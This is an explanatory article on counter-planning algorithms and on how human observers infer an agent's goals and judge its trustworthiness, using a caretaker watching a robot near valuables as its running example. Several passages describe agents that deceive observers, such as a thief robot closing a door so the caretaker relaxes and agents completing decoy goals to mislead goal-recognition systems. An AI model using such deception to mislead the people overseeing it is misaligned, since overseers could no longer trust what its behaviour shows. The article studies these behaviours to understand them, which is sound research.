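# Counter-planning by autonomous agents in view of a human: what it signals and how people judge the agent

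## What is counter-planning, and what changes when a person is watching?

Counter-planning is planning to make some goal unreachable. Police counter-plan when they work out where to put roadblocks so that a fugitive cannot leave the city, and a game-playing program does so when it occupies a site before its opponent can build there. Since the late 1970s, computer scientists have studied how machines can compute such plans, but they have studied much less how people interpret a machine's behavior when they watch it carry one out.

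Suppose a robot is cleaning a few connected rooms. One room holds valuables, and a caretaker who must protect them is watching. The caretaker does not know who sent the robot or why. The robot drives up to the room with the valuables, closes its door, and goes to clean the floor elsewhere. This scene is adapted from *Planning for Signaling in Low-Trust Environments* (Rani, Caglar and Sreedharan, 2026), in which 30 people played this kind of caretaker and saw simulated robots.

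From the corridor, the caretaker can't tell why the robot shut the door. It may be keeping a thief out, or shutting the caretaker out. It may be giving up its own chance to steal, in full view of the one person who worries about that. Or the door may have been in the way of the mop, in which case there was no counter-plan. To tell these apart, the caretaker needs to know what else the robot could have done, and above all whether it can open the door again.

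### Plans, goals and landmarks

A state describes the world at one moment as a list of facts, such as "the robot is in the corridor", "the door is open" and "the valuables are in the safe". An action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which add some facts to the list and delete others. To close the door, the robot must be standing beside it. Closing it deletes "the door is open" and adds "the door is closed". Planning researchers write the new state as γ(s, a) = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a), which is the old state s without the facts that action a deletes and with the facts it adds.

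A goal is a set of facts the agent is meant to make true, and a plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to one where they are true. Each action has a cost, usually one unit, so a plan's cost is often the number of actions in it.

Plans of this sort suit a world where every action works as expected. When outcomes are uncertain, an agent needs a policy, a rule that gives an action for each state, including states the agent tries to avoid. The standard model is the Markov decision process, which specifies the states and actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each action in each state. The reward function represents the agent's purpose, replacing a separate list of goal facts. Rani and colleagues model a caretaker's doubts about a robot's intent as uncertainty about the robot's reward function.

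A landmark is a fact that must become true at some point in every plan that reaches a given goal. If the room with the valuables has one door and no window, "the door is open" is a landmark for carrying them off. An agent that permanently prevents a landmark from becoming true defeats every plan for that goal, including plans that nobody thought of. If the other side can restore the landmark, removing it only delays them, which is why it matters so much whether the robot can reopen the door.

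Goal recognition is inferring an agent's goal from its observed actions. Pozanco, Blanco and colleagues give a very simple example in *Counterplanning in Real-Time Strategy Games through Goal Recognition*. An agent stands six steps from each of two possible goals. It makes one move and is now five steps from one and seven from the other, so the nearer goal becomes the better guess. Fuller methods start with a prior probability for each candidate goal and update it after each action. All of them need a list of candidates in advance and cannot recognise a goal that isn't on it. A caretaker does something similar without calculating probabilities, and already has theft in mind as a possible goal.

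### From prison guards to planning software

The word "counterplanning" comes from Jaime Carbonell, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Later researchers usually credit his journal article *Counterplanning* (1981), on adversary planning in real-world situations, but he had already used the term throughout a technical report, *The Counterplanning Process* (1979). The report described POLITICS, a program that processed short accounts of international conflicts and answered questions about them from the standpoint of a chosen ideology. In one example, the program received the beliefs of an American conservative and the news that the US Congress was expected to approve the Panama Canal treaty. It predicted that Russia would try to control the canal and recommended a vote against the treaty. About forty general strategies, written as if-then rules, were enough to model most conflicts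 of this kind.

Carbonell distinguished obstructive counterplanning, in which one actor tries to thwart another's goal, from constructive counterplanning, in which an actor pursues a goal despite someone else's attempts to block it. His example of the obstructive kind is a prison guard who blocks a prisoner's escape plan if he knows it. If he doesn't, he tries to find out by asking or making threats. If that fails, he imagines himself in the prisoner's place, sees that stealing the key would be a reasonable plan, and keeps the keys out of reach. If he can't think of a likely plan, he takes a general precaution, such as pointing a gun, so that the prisoner can't both escape and stay alive. He gives up when stopping the escape would be worse for him than allowing it, as it might be if he had to hold the gun for the length of the sentence.

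The report also has two stories that bear on how people judge an agent that gets in their way. In the first, Bill is in line for a flight to New York when the woman in front of him buys the last ticket, and he offers her $20 more than she paid. In the second, the buyer is Pete, who intensely dislikes Bill, so Bill looks for a different passenger to buy from. The obstacle is the same in both stories, but Bill sees a different motive behind it and so has a different idea of what might work. Under Carbonell's rules, an actor should explain and ask when a conflict is accidental, and abandon such mild measures when it is intentional. A caretaker in front of a closed door has the same problem as Bill but less information, because nobody has said whether the robot is in the way by accident, like the woman, or on purpose, like Pete.

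In its current technical sense, to counter-plan is to block an opponent's goal. *Counterplanning using Goal Recognition and Landmarks* (2018), by Alberto Pozanco and colleagues at Universidad Carlos III in Madrid, replaced handwritten rules with a general method that infers the opponent's goal and then looks for a landmark the agent can remove in time. The model has a seeking agent, which pursues a goal, and a preventing agent, which starts without a goal and acquires one by watching the seeking agent.

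Definitions of counter-planning differ in how completely the counter-plan must succeed. In the 2018 version, it is enough that the seeking agent does not reach its goal when the two plans are carried out together. If that agent recovers and tries again, a new episode begins. *Anticipatory Counterplanning* (Pozanco, E-Martín and colleagues, 2022) requires the counter-plan to lead to a state from which the opponent cannot reach any of the goals that the preventing agent still considers possible. In the paper's example, police are chasing a terrorist who may leave the city by bus, train or plane. A checkpoint at the bus station alone would not meet this stricter definition, because the terrorist might still leave by train or plane. One drawback, which the paper acknowledges, is that a counter-plan's validity depends on the plan the terrorist is really following, so the police can only find out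 afterwards whether theirs was valid. The stricter definition suits the caretaker better, since the caretaker presumably wants to know that the robot cannot get at the valuables, not just that it has failed to so far.

Both versions assume that the seeking agent doesn't react to what the other agent does. In the 2022 model, each agent sees all of the other's actions, yet the seeking agent never changes its goal or plan, even when it sees a checkpoint go up on its route. This simplification is reasonable for studying how to block someone, but it no longer holds when a person is watching, because a person draws conclusions from what the agent does and acts on them, for example by switching it off.

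### Whose goal the plan blocks

The target of a counter-plan affects what the observer has at stake. In the police example, the target is a third party, so the observer loses nothing when the fugitive fails and may be glad. But the observer can still wonder what else the police would be willing to block.

A counter-plan can also be aimed at the observer, as when the robot shuts the door because the caretaker was about to go in. The person judging the agent is then also the person it has thwarted, and understanding the plan perfectly may lead them to judge the agent more harshly.

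An agent can also counter-plan against a harmful goal that the observer suspects the agent itself of having. The robot closes the door so that it cannot steal. Rani and colleagues compare such behaviour to a person giving up weapons or lying on the ground when an authority figure asks. They call it preemptive commitment, an early move to a state from which the agent can no longer break any normative contract. A normative contract is the observer's expectation that the agent will not take a certain action in a certain state, here that it will not take the valuables when it is standing at the safe. Their paper does not use the term counter-planning, which in its published sense involves two agents with opposed aims. Applying the term here extends that sense.

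The extension still has a formal basis. Rani and colleagues define an imaginary agent that lives in the same world as the robot, has the same actions available, and earns reward only by breaking the caretaker's contracts. A preemptive commitment takes the robot to a place where the imaginary agent could earn no reward. The imaginary agent therefore acts as the seeking agent and the real robot as the preventing agent, even if the imaginary agent exists only in the caretaker's mind.

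The comparison is imperfect because the police succeed as long as the fugitive stays in the city, whatever anybody thinks of them. A robot that never intended to steal doesn't make the valuables any safer by closing the door on itself. Closing the door can help only by changing what the caretaker believes, and a caretaker who misreads the act may end up more worried than before.

### Whether the agent acts for the observer

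An observer's inference also depends on whether the agent takes the observer into account. *Generation of Suspicious Behaviour*, by Masters, Gallagher and colleagues, uses a division that goes back to Sandra Carberry's 1996 review of plan recognition. In keyhole recognition, the agent is unaware of the observer, or is aware but behaves no differently. In intended recognition, the agent knows about the observer and picks actions that make its goal easier to infer. In adversarial recognition, the agent knows about the observer and obstructs the inference to reach a goal the observer doesn't expect.

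Closing the door can fall into any of these categories. A robot that closes every door it passes is a keyhole case. One that closes this door to reassure the caretaker belongs under intended recognition. A thief with a second way in might close it so that the caretaker relaxes, which would be adversarial. The caretaker has to interpret the action without knowing which case applies, and may never find out. Masters and colleagues point out that a successful deception may be discovered only after the agent has reached its real goal, or not at all. They also attribute suspicion to the observer rather than the behaviour, since one person may find a sequence of actions harmless and another may find it alarming, depending on their expectations, prior knowledge and tolerance for risk.

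Roboticists have worked mostly on the cooperative case. They study legibility, the degree to which behaviour lets an observer infer the agent's goal quickly and correctly. Making a robot's goal easier to infer does not necessarily put people at ease. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on humanoid robots, reports that in a collaborative task with a robot called HERB, legible motion cut the time people needed to infer the goal by 33% but did not make them feel safer.

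### Trust, trustworthiness and the stop button

People use "trust in a robot" to mean several things that experiments measure separately. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them. Actual trustworthiness is a property of the system. Perceived trustworthiness is one person's assessment of that property for a given task at a given time. Trust, in a definition taken from the organisational researchers Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, is the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions in the expectation that the party will do something that matters to the person trusting it. Trusting behaviour is what people then do, such as leaving the robot alone with a safe.

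Mayer and colleagues divide perceived trustworthiness into ability, benevolence and integrity (adherence to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable). The caretaker doubts the robot's benevolence rather than its ability, and greater ability would make it a more dangerous thief. Rani and colleagues argue that explanations, the usual remedy for distrust of AI, do little to resolve doubts about benevolence, because a robot's assurance that it means no harm is unlikely to calm someone who is convinced that it does.

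People can overestimate or underestimate how trustworthy a system is. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) calls it misuse when people trust a system too much and rely on it when they shouldn't. Disuse is when they trust a good system too little and leave it idle. A door that locks permanently is unusual because it can affect both how trustworthy the robot is and how trustworthy it seems. The lock makes the robot safer, at least for that room, because even a malicious robot could no longer get in, whether or not the caretaker notices.

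Rani and colleagues also have a mathematical notion of trust, which they adapt from earlier work by Zahedi and others. Trust in a contract C is the probability that the agent will keep it, averaged over the policies that the observer thinks the agent may be following:

T(C) = Σ P(C | π) · P_H(π)

Here π is a policy, P_H(π) is the probability the human gives to that policy, and P(C | π) is the human's estimate of the probability that an agent following it will keep the contract. Suppose a caretaker thinks there is a 75% chance that the robot follows a harmless cleaning policy and a 25% chance that it follows a thieving one. If the cleaning policy always keeps the contract and the thieving policy never does, trust is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.75. If the robot then does something a thieving robot probably wouldn't do, the caretaker gives the thieving policy a lower probability, and trust rises.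 In Schlicker and colleagues' terms, this number is closer to perceived trustworthiness than to trust, because it measures what the caretaker expects but not how much risk the caretaker will accept.

The experiments measure people's reactions mainly by ratings and interventions. In the study by Rani and colleagues, participants watched a robot and then rated it from 1 to 7 on ten items. Four items, on predictability, reliability, faith and overall trust, came from a questionnaire that Bonnie Muir published in 1994. The other six covered, among other things, whether the robot seemed to intend damage, whether it was hiding its intentions and whether it kept to the rules. Participants could also stop the robot if they believed it might harm what they were guarding, and the researchers counted how many did.

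In the study by Masters and colleagues, participants could press "Suspicious", which notified security and unlocked a "Stop" button, or "Safe", which ended the video. The software recorded the time of each press, so the researchers could measure how long someone stayed wary before acting, which a rating given after the event cannot capture.

Measures of trust and measures of behaviour can't replace each other. Schlicker and colleagues note that the stakes of a decision also affect behaviour, so a person with a high opinion of a system may still do the job personally if a mistake would be serious. Someone under time pressure may also rely on a system without trusting it much. Pressing a stop button is likewise an imperfect sign of distrust, since a caretaker who is nearly sure that a cleaning robot is harmless might still stop it because a dirty floor is better than stolen valuables.

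## How does an agent work out a counter-plan?

An agent trying to stop an opponent has to decide what to block and how soon to start, usually before it knows the opponent's goal. *Counterplanning using Goal Recognition and Landmarks* breaks this decision into four steps. The same program can set up a police checkpoint or change a root password, if someone has described the facts and actions of that world in the planner's language.

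### From watching to blocking

The agent begins with a list of goals the opponent might have. After watching some of the opponent's actions, it runs a planner twice for each goal, to find the optimal plan that includes those actions and the optimal plan that does not. If the actions are a detour on the way to a goal, that goal becomes less probable (the next section gives the calculation). The agent keeps the most probable goal, or several if they tie.

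It then extracts the landmarks the opponent still has to pass through. If several goals are tied, it keeps only the landmarks common to all of them, because removing any one of these defeats the opponent whichever goal is real.

Next, the agent chooses a landmark to attack. It discards any that its own actions cannot remove. For each of the others, it compares the length of the opponent's shortest plan for reaching the landmark with the length of its own shortest plan for removing it. Every action takes one time step, so a plan's length is also the time it takes. A landmark qualifies if the agent can remove it before the opponent reaches it, or at the same time, because in this model the agent acts first when two actions clash. Of the landmarks that qualify, it picks the one the opponent would reach soonest. It then uses ordinary planning to find a way to remove that landmark.

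In the paper's example, cameras spot a terrorist at a junction, L1, and goal recognition suggests the airport is the target. The route there passes through L2 and L3. The police can set up one checkpoint. They are too late to stop the terrorist at L1 but could do so at L2, L3 or the airport, and the method sends them to L2.

Comparing arrival times can make the agent discard a landmark it could still block. Suppose the terrorist must phone an accomplice from a public booth before leaving. Working phones are then a landmark, but because they work from the start, the opponent counts as reaching that landmark at time zero. The agent therefore discards it, even if the police could easily cut the lines. In 2022, Pozanco and colleagues changed the test so that the agent compares its own time with the last step at which the opponent still needs the landmark.

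### How well the first version worked

The 2018 paper tried the method in five simulated worlds, with ten random problems for each setting. The opponent might be delivering packages, in which case the agent could break a truck or a plane. It might be fleeing across a road map, attacking computers, or stacking blocks that the agent could paint to make them impossible to pick up. In the fifth world it crossed a grid with locked doors, and the agent could steal a key or change a lock. The agent saw between 10% and 70% of the opponent's plan before it responded. These are the shares of opponents it stopped when using the fastest of three planners:

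| World | 10% seen | 30% seen | 50% seen | 70% seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package delivery | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Road map, 20 places | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Road map, 50 places | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Computer intrusion | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Painted blocks | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Grid with doors | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

Watching for longer usually improves the guess about the goal, but it leaves the opponent with fewer landmarks still to pass. The researchers left out tests with more than 70% of the plan visible because performance fell so quickly. The agent could sometimes stop the opponent even when it guessed the wrong goal. With 10% of the plan visible in the blocks world, it named the right goal in two of ten problems but stopped the opponent in four, because the goal it wrongly chose shared a landmark with the real one.

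The grid result deserves more weight than its place at the bottom of the table suggests. In the other four worlds a block took a single action, as if the police could set up a checkpoint anywhere in the city without driving there. In the grid the agent had to walk to the door or the key, as a robot in a building would, and its counter-plans averaged 4.5 actions. Each setting had ten problems, so a difference of 0.2 is two problems. The paper compared planners only with each other, not with any other way of blocking, so it doesn't show how much the landmarks contribute.

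### The guard and the bridge

An example shows the disadvantage of waiting. A thief is heading for exit A or exit B, and the guard doesn't know which. Both routes cross the same bridge. The thief needs 6 steps to reach the bridge and 9 to reach either exit. From where he stands, the guard needs 4 steps to reach and close the bridge and 8 to reach and close either exit. The thief's route is the same for both exits until step 7, when he turns towards one of them.

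| Guard sets off | Target | Guard is there at | Thief is there at | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | Bridge | Step 4 | Step 6 | Thief stopped |
| At once | Gate A | Step 8 | Step 9 | Thief stopped only if he chose A |
| After step 7 | Bridge | Step 11 | Step 6 | Too late |
| After step 7 | The correct gate | Step 15 | Step 9 | Too late |

The guard can wait only one step and still close the bridge ahead of the thief, but he can't tell which exit the thief is heading for until step 7. Better goal recognition would not help, because the thief's earlier moves give no evidence of the exit. The guard can succeed only by closing the bridge, which is on the way to both exits, before he knows which one the thief will take.

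The 2018 method would find the bridge, since the two exits tie at the start and the bridge is a landmark for both. Pozanco and colleagues tested almost this situation in StarCraft, a strategy game in which players gather resources, build bases and fight. They used five small scenarios with one unit on each side. In one, the map was shaped like a Y, and the opponent started at the bottom and could have been heading for either of two mineral fields or the agent's base, all beyond the fork. The agent occupied the narrow point in the middle after seeing 1.4% of the opponent's plan, and the opponent completed only a fifth of that plan.

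The agent won four of the five scenarios. It lost in a maze with three mineral fields, where two routes led to every point and the possible goals had no usable landmark in common. The agent stood still and watched until the opponent had carried out almost 80% of its plan, then couldn't cross the maze in time. The researchers had designed most of the scenarios so that blocking was possible, and they acknowledged that the agent lost time by standing still. The agent also took between 3 and 24 seconds to produce a counter-plan, on maps no more than half the usual size, while the opponent kept moving.

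### Moving before the goal is known

The 2018 agent's weakness is that when no landmark common to the likeliest goals is within its reach, it does nothing until one is. The anticipatory version of 2022 still blocks a common landmark as soon as it can, but until then it moves to a position from which it could block the largest number of possible goals.

If there is no bridge and the thief shows his choice at step 3, a guard who has stood still needs eight more steps and reaches the correct gate at step 11, two steps late. If the routes to both gates start along the same street, the guard can walk down it for the first three steps. He then needs five more and arrives at step 8, one step ahead of the thief.

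The algorithm finds such positions by computing a centroid, the reachable state with the lowest weighted average cost to a set of targets:

(1/|G|) Σ w_G · h*(s, G)

Here s is a state, each target G is the removal of a landmark that the agent can still reach in time, h*(s, G) is the lowest cost of any plan from s to G, and w_G is the target's weight. A landmark that serves several of the opponent's possible goals weighs more. In the paper's police example, the terrorist can escape by bus, train or plane. Three street cells lie on the way to both the bus and the train, so each appears twice in a list of nine entries and gets a weight of 2/9. The cells at the bus station, train station and airport get 1/9 each. The patrol car first moves one cell towards the middle. The terrorist then moves north, which rules out the airport, and the car's next move closes a street on both remaining routes.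 If the car had waited to see the terrorist's first move, no counter-plan would have existed.

The policy can backfire because it relies on averages. *Goal Reasoning for Autonomous Agents Using Automated Planning* (Pozanco, 2020), the doctoral thesis behind much of this work, presents a constructed map on which a car can stop an escape through the airport if it stays where it is, but not if it heads for the centroid.

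In 2022 Pozanco and colleagues ran 100 random tasks in each of four worlds. Police Control was a 10-by-10 street grid with three possible exits. In Painted Blocks the agent had to fetch paint from other rooms before it could spoil one of five words. In Rovers & Martians a Martian sabotaged a rover's experiments, and in Human Resources one company tried to keep another from hiring a particular graduate. They compared the centroid with standing still and with two cruder ways of keeping busy, and measured the share of opponents stopped:

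| World | Stand still | Move at random | Head for one random target | Head for the centroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police Control | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Painted Blocks | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Rovers & Martians | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Human Resources | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The gain is largest where the agent has to travel. The Martian can reach any location in one action, so a head start helps little, and there the centroid did no better than picking a target at random. A difference of 0.1 on a hundred tasks could also be partly luck. The paper concludes that even random movement usually beats doing nothing, but on these rounded figures it helped in only one of the four worlds. The highest possible success rate was below 1.0, because the tasks were random and the agent could not have succeeded in some of them.

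### Guarantees and what they cost

Pozanco separates weak counter-plans, which succeed only against some of the opponent's possible plans, from strong ones, which succeed against all of them. He proves that one version of the algorithm finds a strong counter-plan whenever one exists. The proof assumes that the opponent takes an optimal route until it sees the agent move, after which it may do anything.

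An agent that must guarantee its plan will work produces plans less often. In the thesis's version of the delivery world, the strict algorithm never produced a plan, because the opponent could always drive a vehicle away in one step. A looser version that accepted weak plans stopped up to 40% of the deliveries. In the painted-blocks tests, the looser version stopped up to 60% of opponents, but only 10% to 50% of its plans worked, depending on the setting, while every plan the strict version produced worked.

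Anticipation also helped the strict version. Acting early raised its success from 0.2 to 0.5 in Police Control, from 0.2 to 0.7 in Painted Blocks and from 0.6 to 0.7 in Rovers & Martians. This took very few early moves, about three per successful episode in Police Control and little more than one in the other two worlds.

### When the assumptions fail

These methods depend on a complete list of goals. If the thief has a boat hidden on the near bank, and the guard's list contains only exits A and B, the guard will close the bridge on time and wait there while the thief rows away. If the boat is added to the list, the three goals have no landmark in common, and the guard loses the only move that was sure to work. Extra goals also slow the computation. Pozanco found that they lengthened it more than larger maps did, mainly because recognition solves two planning problems for every goal.

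The methods also assume that a landmark stays removed, and preemptive commitment depends on the same condition. If the thief can reopen the bridge in three steps, closing it only delays his arrival at the gate from step 9 to step 12. The delay is useful only if the guard does something with those three steps.

The most fragile assumption is that the agent has a good model of its opponent. The agent must know everything the opponent can do. If the thief can swim, for example, he doesn't have to cross the bridge, so the bridge isn't a landmark. The agent must also see every action, so the StarCraft experiments switched off the "fog of war" that normally hides the other side. Finally, the opponent must pursue its goal fairly directly and ignore the agent, but a thief who sees a guard on the bridge may give up on both exits and hide. *Contested Route Planning* (2025) drops the assumption of a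 fixed plan and models a traveller who must choose a route knowing that a fully adaptive opponent will pick the most damaging response to it. A thief who planned this way would expect the guard at the bridge before setting out.

An opponent may also act to mislead the agent about its goal. Serina, Chiari and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Deception and Interference in Online Goal Recognition Systems*, tested two leading recognition programs against agents that first completed a decoy goal resembling their real one. One program ranked the true goal first after 11.1% of observations, down from 43.6%, and the other after 18.6%, down from 50.3%. The study measured recognition, not blocking, but an agent that relies on recognition to choose its landmarks would be misled too. The guard at the bridge is better protected than most, because the thief gains nothing by pretending to prefer exit A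 as long as both exits lie across the water.

### What counted as success

Apart from computing time, the blocking experiments measured whether the opponent failed, how much of its plan it completed first, and how long the counter-plan was. The opponent was a program with a stored plan, and no person watched or gave an opinion. As of 2026, this line of work appears to include no trial in which people judged a counter-planning agent. Very different acts can therefore get the same score. In one StarCraft scenario, the agent kept its opponent from training either of two kinds of soldier by attacking the barracks that both required, and this scored the same as standing in a narrow passage. Acting in anticipation can also make the agent's purpose hard for an onlooker to see. The patrol car sets off for the middle of town before the terrorist has moved, and a bystander who doesn't know about the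 three stations can't tell why.

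## What does a counter-plan tell an observer about the agent's goals?

A bystander who sees a patrol car head for the middle of town, or a robot shut a door, has to infer the agent's goal by asking which goal would make the action sensible. Researchers call this inverse planning, since planning starts with a goal and works out the actions. Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky (2024), in *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference*, trace the idea to two groups that reached it independently at about the same time. Chris Baker and colleagues proposed it in 2009 as a model of how people understand each other, and Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner used it to make software recognise goals.

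### Working backwards from the action

Both versions use Bayes' rule, a formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) applies it to a single action:

P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) · P(goal)

P(goal) is how probable the observer thought the goal was before seeing the action. P(action | goal) is the chance that an agent with that goal would take this action. The observer estimates this chance by imagining how such an agent would plan, and the better the action serves the goal, the higher the chance. The sign ∝ means that the observer calculates a value for every candidate goal and then scales the values so that they add up to 1.

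When an agent is travelling towards something, the observer can estimate that chance from distances alone. Masters and colleagues use this formula, which goes back to Ramírez and Geffner:

P(g | s_n) = α · exp(−(cost(s_n, g) − cost(s_0, g)))

Here s_0 is the state the agent started in, s_n is its present state, cost(s, g) is the lowest cost of reaching goal g from state s, and α is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Every goal starts out equally probable.

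Suppose a robot starts 10 steps from each of two goals, and after four moves it is 6 steps from the first and 12 from the second. The distance to the first goal has changed by 6 − 10 = −4, so that goal's weight is exp(4), or about 54.6. The distance to the second has changed by 12 − 10 = 2, so its weight is exp(−2), or about 0.135. Dividing each weight by their sum gives a probability of about 99.8% for the first goal and 0.2% for the second.

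The formula penalises detours. If the robot is heading for the first goal, its whole trip will take 4 + 6 = 10 steps, the fewest possible. If it is heading for the second, the trip will take 4 + 12 = 16 steps, six more than necessary. Each extra step makes a goal about 2.7 times less probable relative to the other goals. The 2018 counter-planning program measured detours by running its planner twice for each goal. The formula above needs less computation, but it requires an observer who can see everything the agent does.

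The penalty of 2.7 per step is a modelling choice, and it makes the observer very sure very quickly. With half the penalty in the exponent, the first goal would have a probability of about 95% after the same four moves. The observer's prior beliefs also matter. With the original penalty, an observer who had initially given the first goal a 1% chance would now give it about 80%.

An agent can also look suspicious just because of where it is. Suppose the safe and the cleaning cupboard are 12 steps apart and equally far from where the robot started. Under the formula, the safe is the more likely goal whenever the robot is less than 6 steps from it, even if the robot is there to mop the floor. Masters and colleagues calculate this distance for any goal and call it the radius of maximum probability.

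### What a closed door reveals

Distances help less when the robot shuts a door, because shutting it doesn't bring the robot nearer to anything. The caretaker has to go back to Bayes' rule and ask what kind of agent would shut the door. Suppose the caretaker is considering three candidates: a guard, who wants the valuables to stay where they are; a thief, who wants to carry them off; and a rival, who wants sole control of them and so wants to keep everyone else away. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

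| Candidate | Probability before | Chance of closing the door | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.180 | 59% |
| Thief | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.006 | 2% |
| Rival | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.120 | 39% |

A counter-plan is good evidence of what an agent opposes, but it can leave open what the agent wants. The closed door all but rules out the thief, so the caretaker can now be 98% sure that the agent opposes other people getting at the valuables. The caretaker is much less sure why, because the guard and the rival both oppose this but have different goals, and the caretaker would welcome only the guard.

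To tell whether the robot is a guard or a rival, the caretaker needs to see it respond to something the two would treat differently, such as the caretaker's own arrival. If a guard would open the door for the caretaker nine times in ten, and a rival or a thief only one time in ten, seeing the robot open the door would raise the probability that it is a guard from 59% to about 93%. Watching it close more doors on strangers would help far less, because guards and rivals both have reason to do that.

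The result also depends on what else the agent could have done. If fire rules required every robot to close every door, all three candidates would have closed it, and the caretaker would have learned nothing. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (Chen, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which two people share a burrito. They look like close friends or a couple, unless the food truck was nearly out of food and sharing was the only way for both to eat. In six experiments, 1,554 participants read everyday stories like this one. A model that weighed each option's appeal, physical effort and social discomfort captured what readers inferred about the pair's wishes, surroundings and relationship. The thief's 2% in the table is likewise based on an assumption about options, namely that closing the door would hinder a thief. It would be much too low for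 a thief who could easily open the door again.

An obstacle can be informative even when it is easy to get past. For example, most people understand that a rope across an entrance means they should stay out. *People can use the placement of objects to infer communicative goals* (Lopez-Brau and Jara-Ettinger, 2023) found that participants in the United States and among the Tsimane', a farming and foraging people of the Bolivian Amazon, could work out such messages without an existing convention. They did this by considering why someone would have put the object there. A caretaker may likewise take a door that the robot has closed but not locked as a request to keep out, though it may be unclear whom the robot is asking.

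### How well people recognise blocking

For ordinary goals, people come fairly close to the ideal observer described by the calculations above. In *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026), participants either saw an agent act on some blocks and judged which of two final arrangements it was aiming for, or saw the result and judged which action had produced it. Their judgements correlated with those of an inverse-planning model at r = 0.88, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

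Blocking is harder to model, because the blocker's goal is about somebody else's goal. Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009), in *Help or Hinder*, gave it a mathematical form. The agent's reward in a state is

R_j = ρ · E[R_i] − c

where E[R_i] is the reward it expects the other agent to get, c is the cost of its own action, and ρ is how much it cares about the other. A helper has a positive ρ and gains when the other does well. A hinderer has a negative ρ and gains when the other does badly. The formula doesn't mention doors or pushing, so a hinderer can use any method that works, just as a counter-planner can remove any landmark within reach.

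To test it, the researchers showed 20 adults animations of a maze with a small agent, a large agent, a flower and a tree. The large agent could push the small one around, and in half of the 24 scenarios it could also push a boulder. Participants watched 96 clips, cut off at various points, and chose one of four goals for the large agent: reach the flower, reach the tree, help or hinder. The inverse-planning model's predictions correlated with their judgements at 0.86 for helping and 0.81 for hindering. A simpler model, which used only visual cues such as distance and movement, had correlations of 0.67 and 0.66, though it did slightly better than inverse planning on the flower and the tree. The cue model also predicted judgements poorly when the methods were new. When the researchers fitted it to the scenarios without a boulder and tested it on those with one, the correlation was only 0.42.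 People seem to recognise blocking by its effect on what the other agent is trying to do, since it has no typical look.

A single step can be enough to change what observers think an agent wants. In one scenario, the large agent wandered over the flower and the tree, so it might have wanted either, and then moved into the small agent's path. Participants immediately inferred that it meant to hinder the small agent. They were also sometimes quicker than the model to infer a social motive. When the large agent nudged the small one a step closer to the flower and then left for the tree, participants took this as help, but the model did not, because the small agent was almost there anyway.

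Participants in that experiment could answer "hinder" but could not say why the agent was hindering. A newer experiment, in *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (Ying, Huang and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to testing the difference between the guard and the rival. It used animations of two agents pushing objects around, and separated "opposing" pairs, in which one agent's goal is to stop the other, from "competing" pairs, in which both want the same object in different places. Two hundred people judged 100 videos, with 20 people judging each video. They were right 89% of the time about whether the two agents were friendly, neutral or adversarial, and 78% of the time about what each agent wanted. Part of that gap must come from the number of possible answers, since there were three relationships and 36 goals. Still, the gap fits the pattern in the table, where hostility to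 someone's plan is easier to detect than the reason for it.

People identified 76% of goals correctly in the competing pairs, nearly as high as their overall rate. Ying and colleagues' model got 59% and often mistook a competitor for an agent that only wanted to obstruct. These results may overstate the caretaker's chances of identifying a robot's goal, because a viewer can see which way each side pulls in a tug-of-war, but a robot that closes a door and leaves gives no such clue. Ying and colleagues note that once two agents are pressed against each other, the blocked agent's goal becomes hard to infer, and that its path before contact is often a better indication.

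Observers can infer an agent's goal from how long it thinks as well as from what it does. Zhang and colleagues asked 100 people to judge which of two places a player of Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, was trying to push a box to. People relied most on the moves, but they also used thinking time, chiefly when the moves fitted both goals. A long pause suggests that the player faces a hard problem or is choosing between routes. A robot that hesitates before closing a door might therefore give a different impression from one that closes it without pausing.

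Human observers also depart from the ideal calculation by allowing for mistakes. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) tested this with a puzzle about gems behind locked doors and a block-stacking task. A model of agents that can have mistaken plans, and can lock themselves out of the house, for example, matched people's inferences better than models of nearly perfect planners. To such an observer, a robot that shuts itself out of the room may have made a mistake on its way to the valuables. *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations* (Nakahashi and Yamada, 2018) reports that people also favour predictable plans when there are many ways to reach a goal. That bias could count against an anticipatory counter-planner like the patrol car, which first moves towards a place that nobody is trying to reach.

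An observer who correctly infers why an agent blocked one person may still learn little about whom it will block next. In *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* (Pepe, Woo and colleagues, 2026), infants of 14 and 15 months watched a character struggle to push a boulder uphill. A second character helped and a third pushed the boulder back down. When the hinderer later helped the same character, the infants looked for 20.9 seconds, compared with 17.2 when the helper did. Psychologists take longer looking as a sign of surprise. When the character in need was a newcomer, the infants looked for 19.6 seconds when the helper helped and 19.4 when the hinderer did. Each experiment had 52 infants. They seem to have taken the blocking as specific to those two characters, not as part of the hinderer's general nature. However, the test scenes showed only helping,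 so the study didn't test whether infants would expect the hinderer to block a stranger. A caretaker who took the infants' view would conclude from the closed door only that the robot is against this particular visitor.

### From inferred intention to trust

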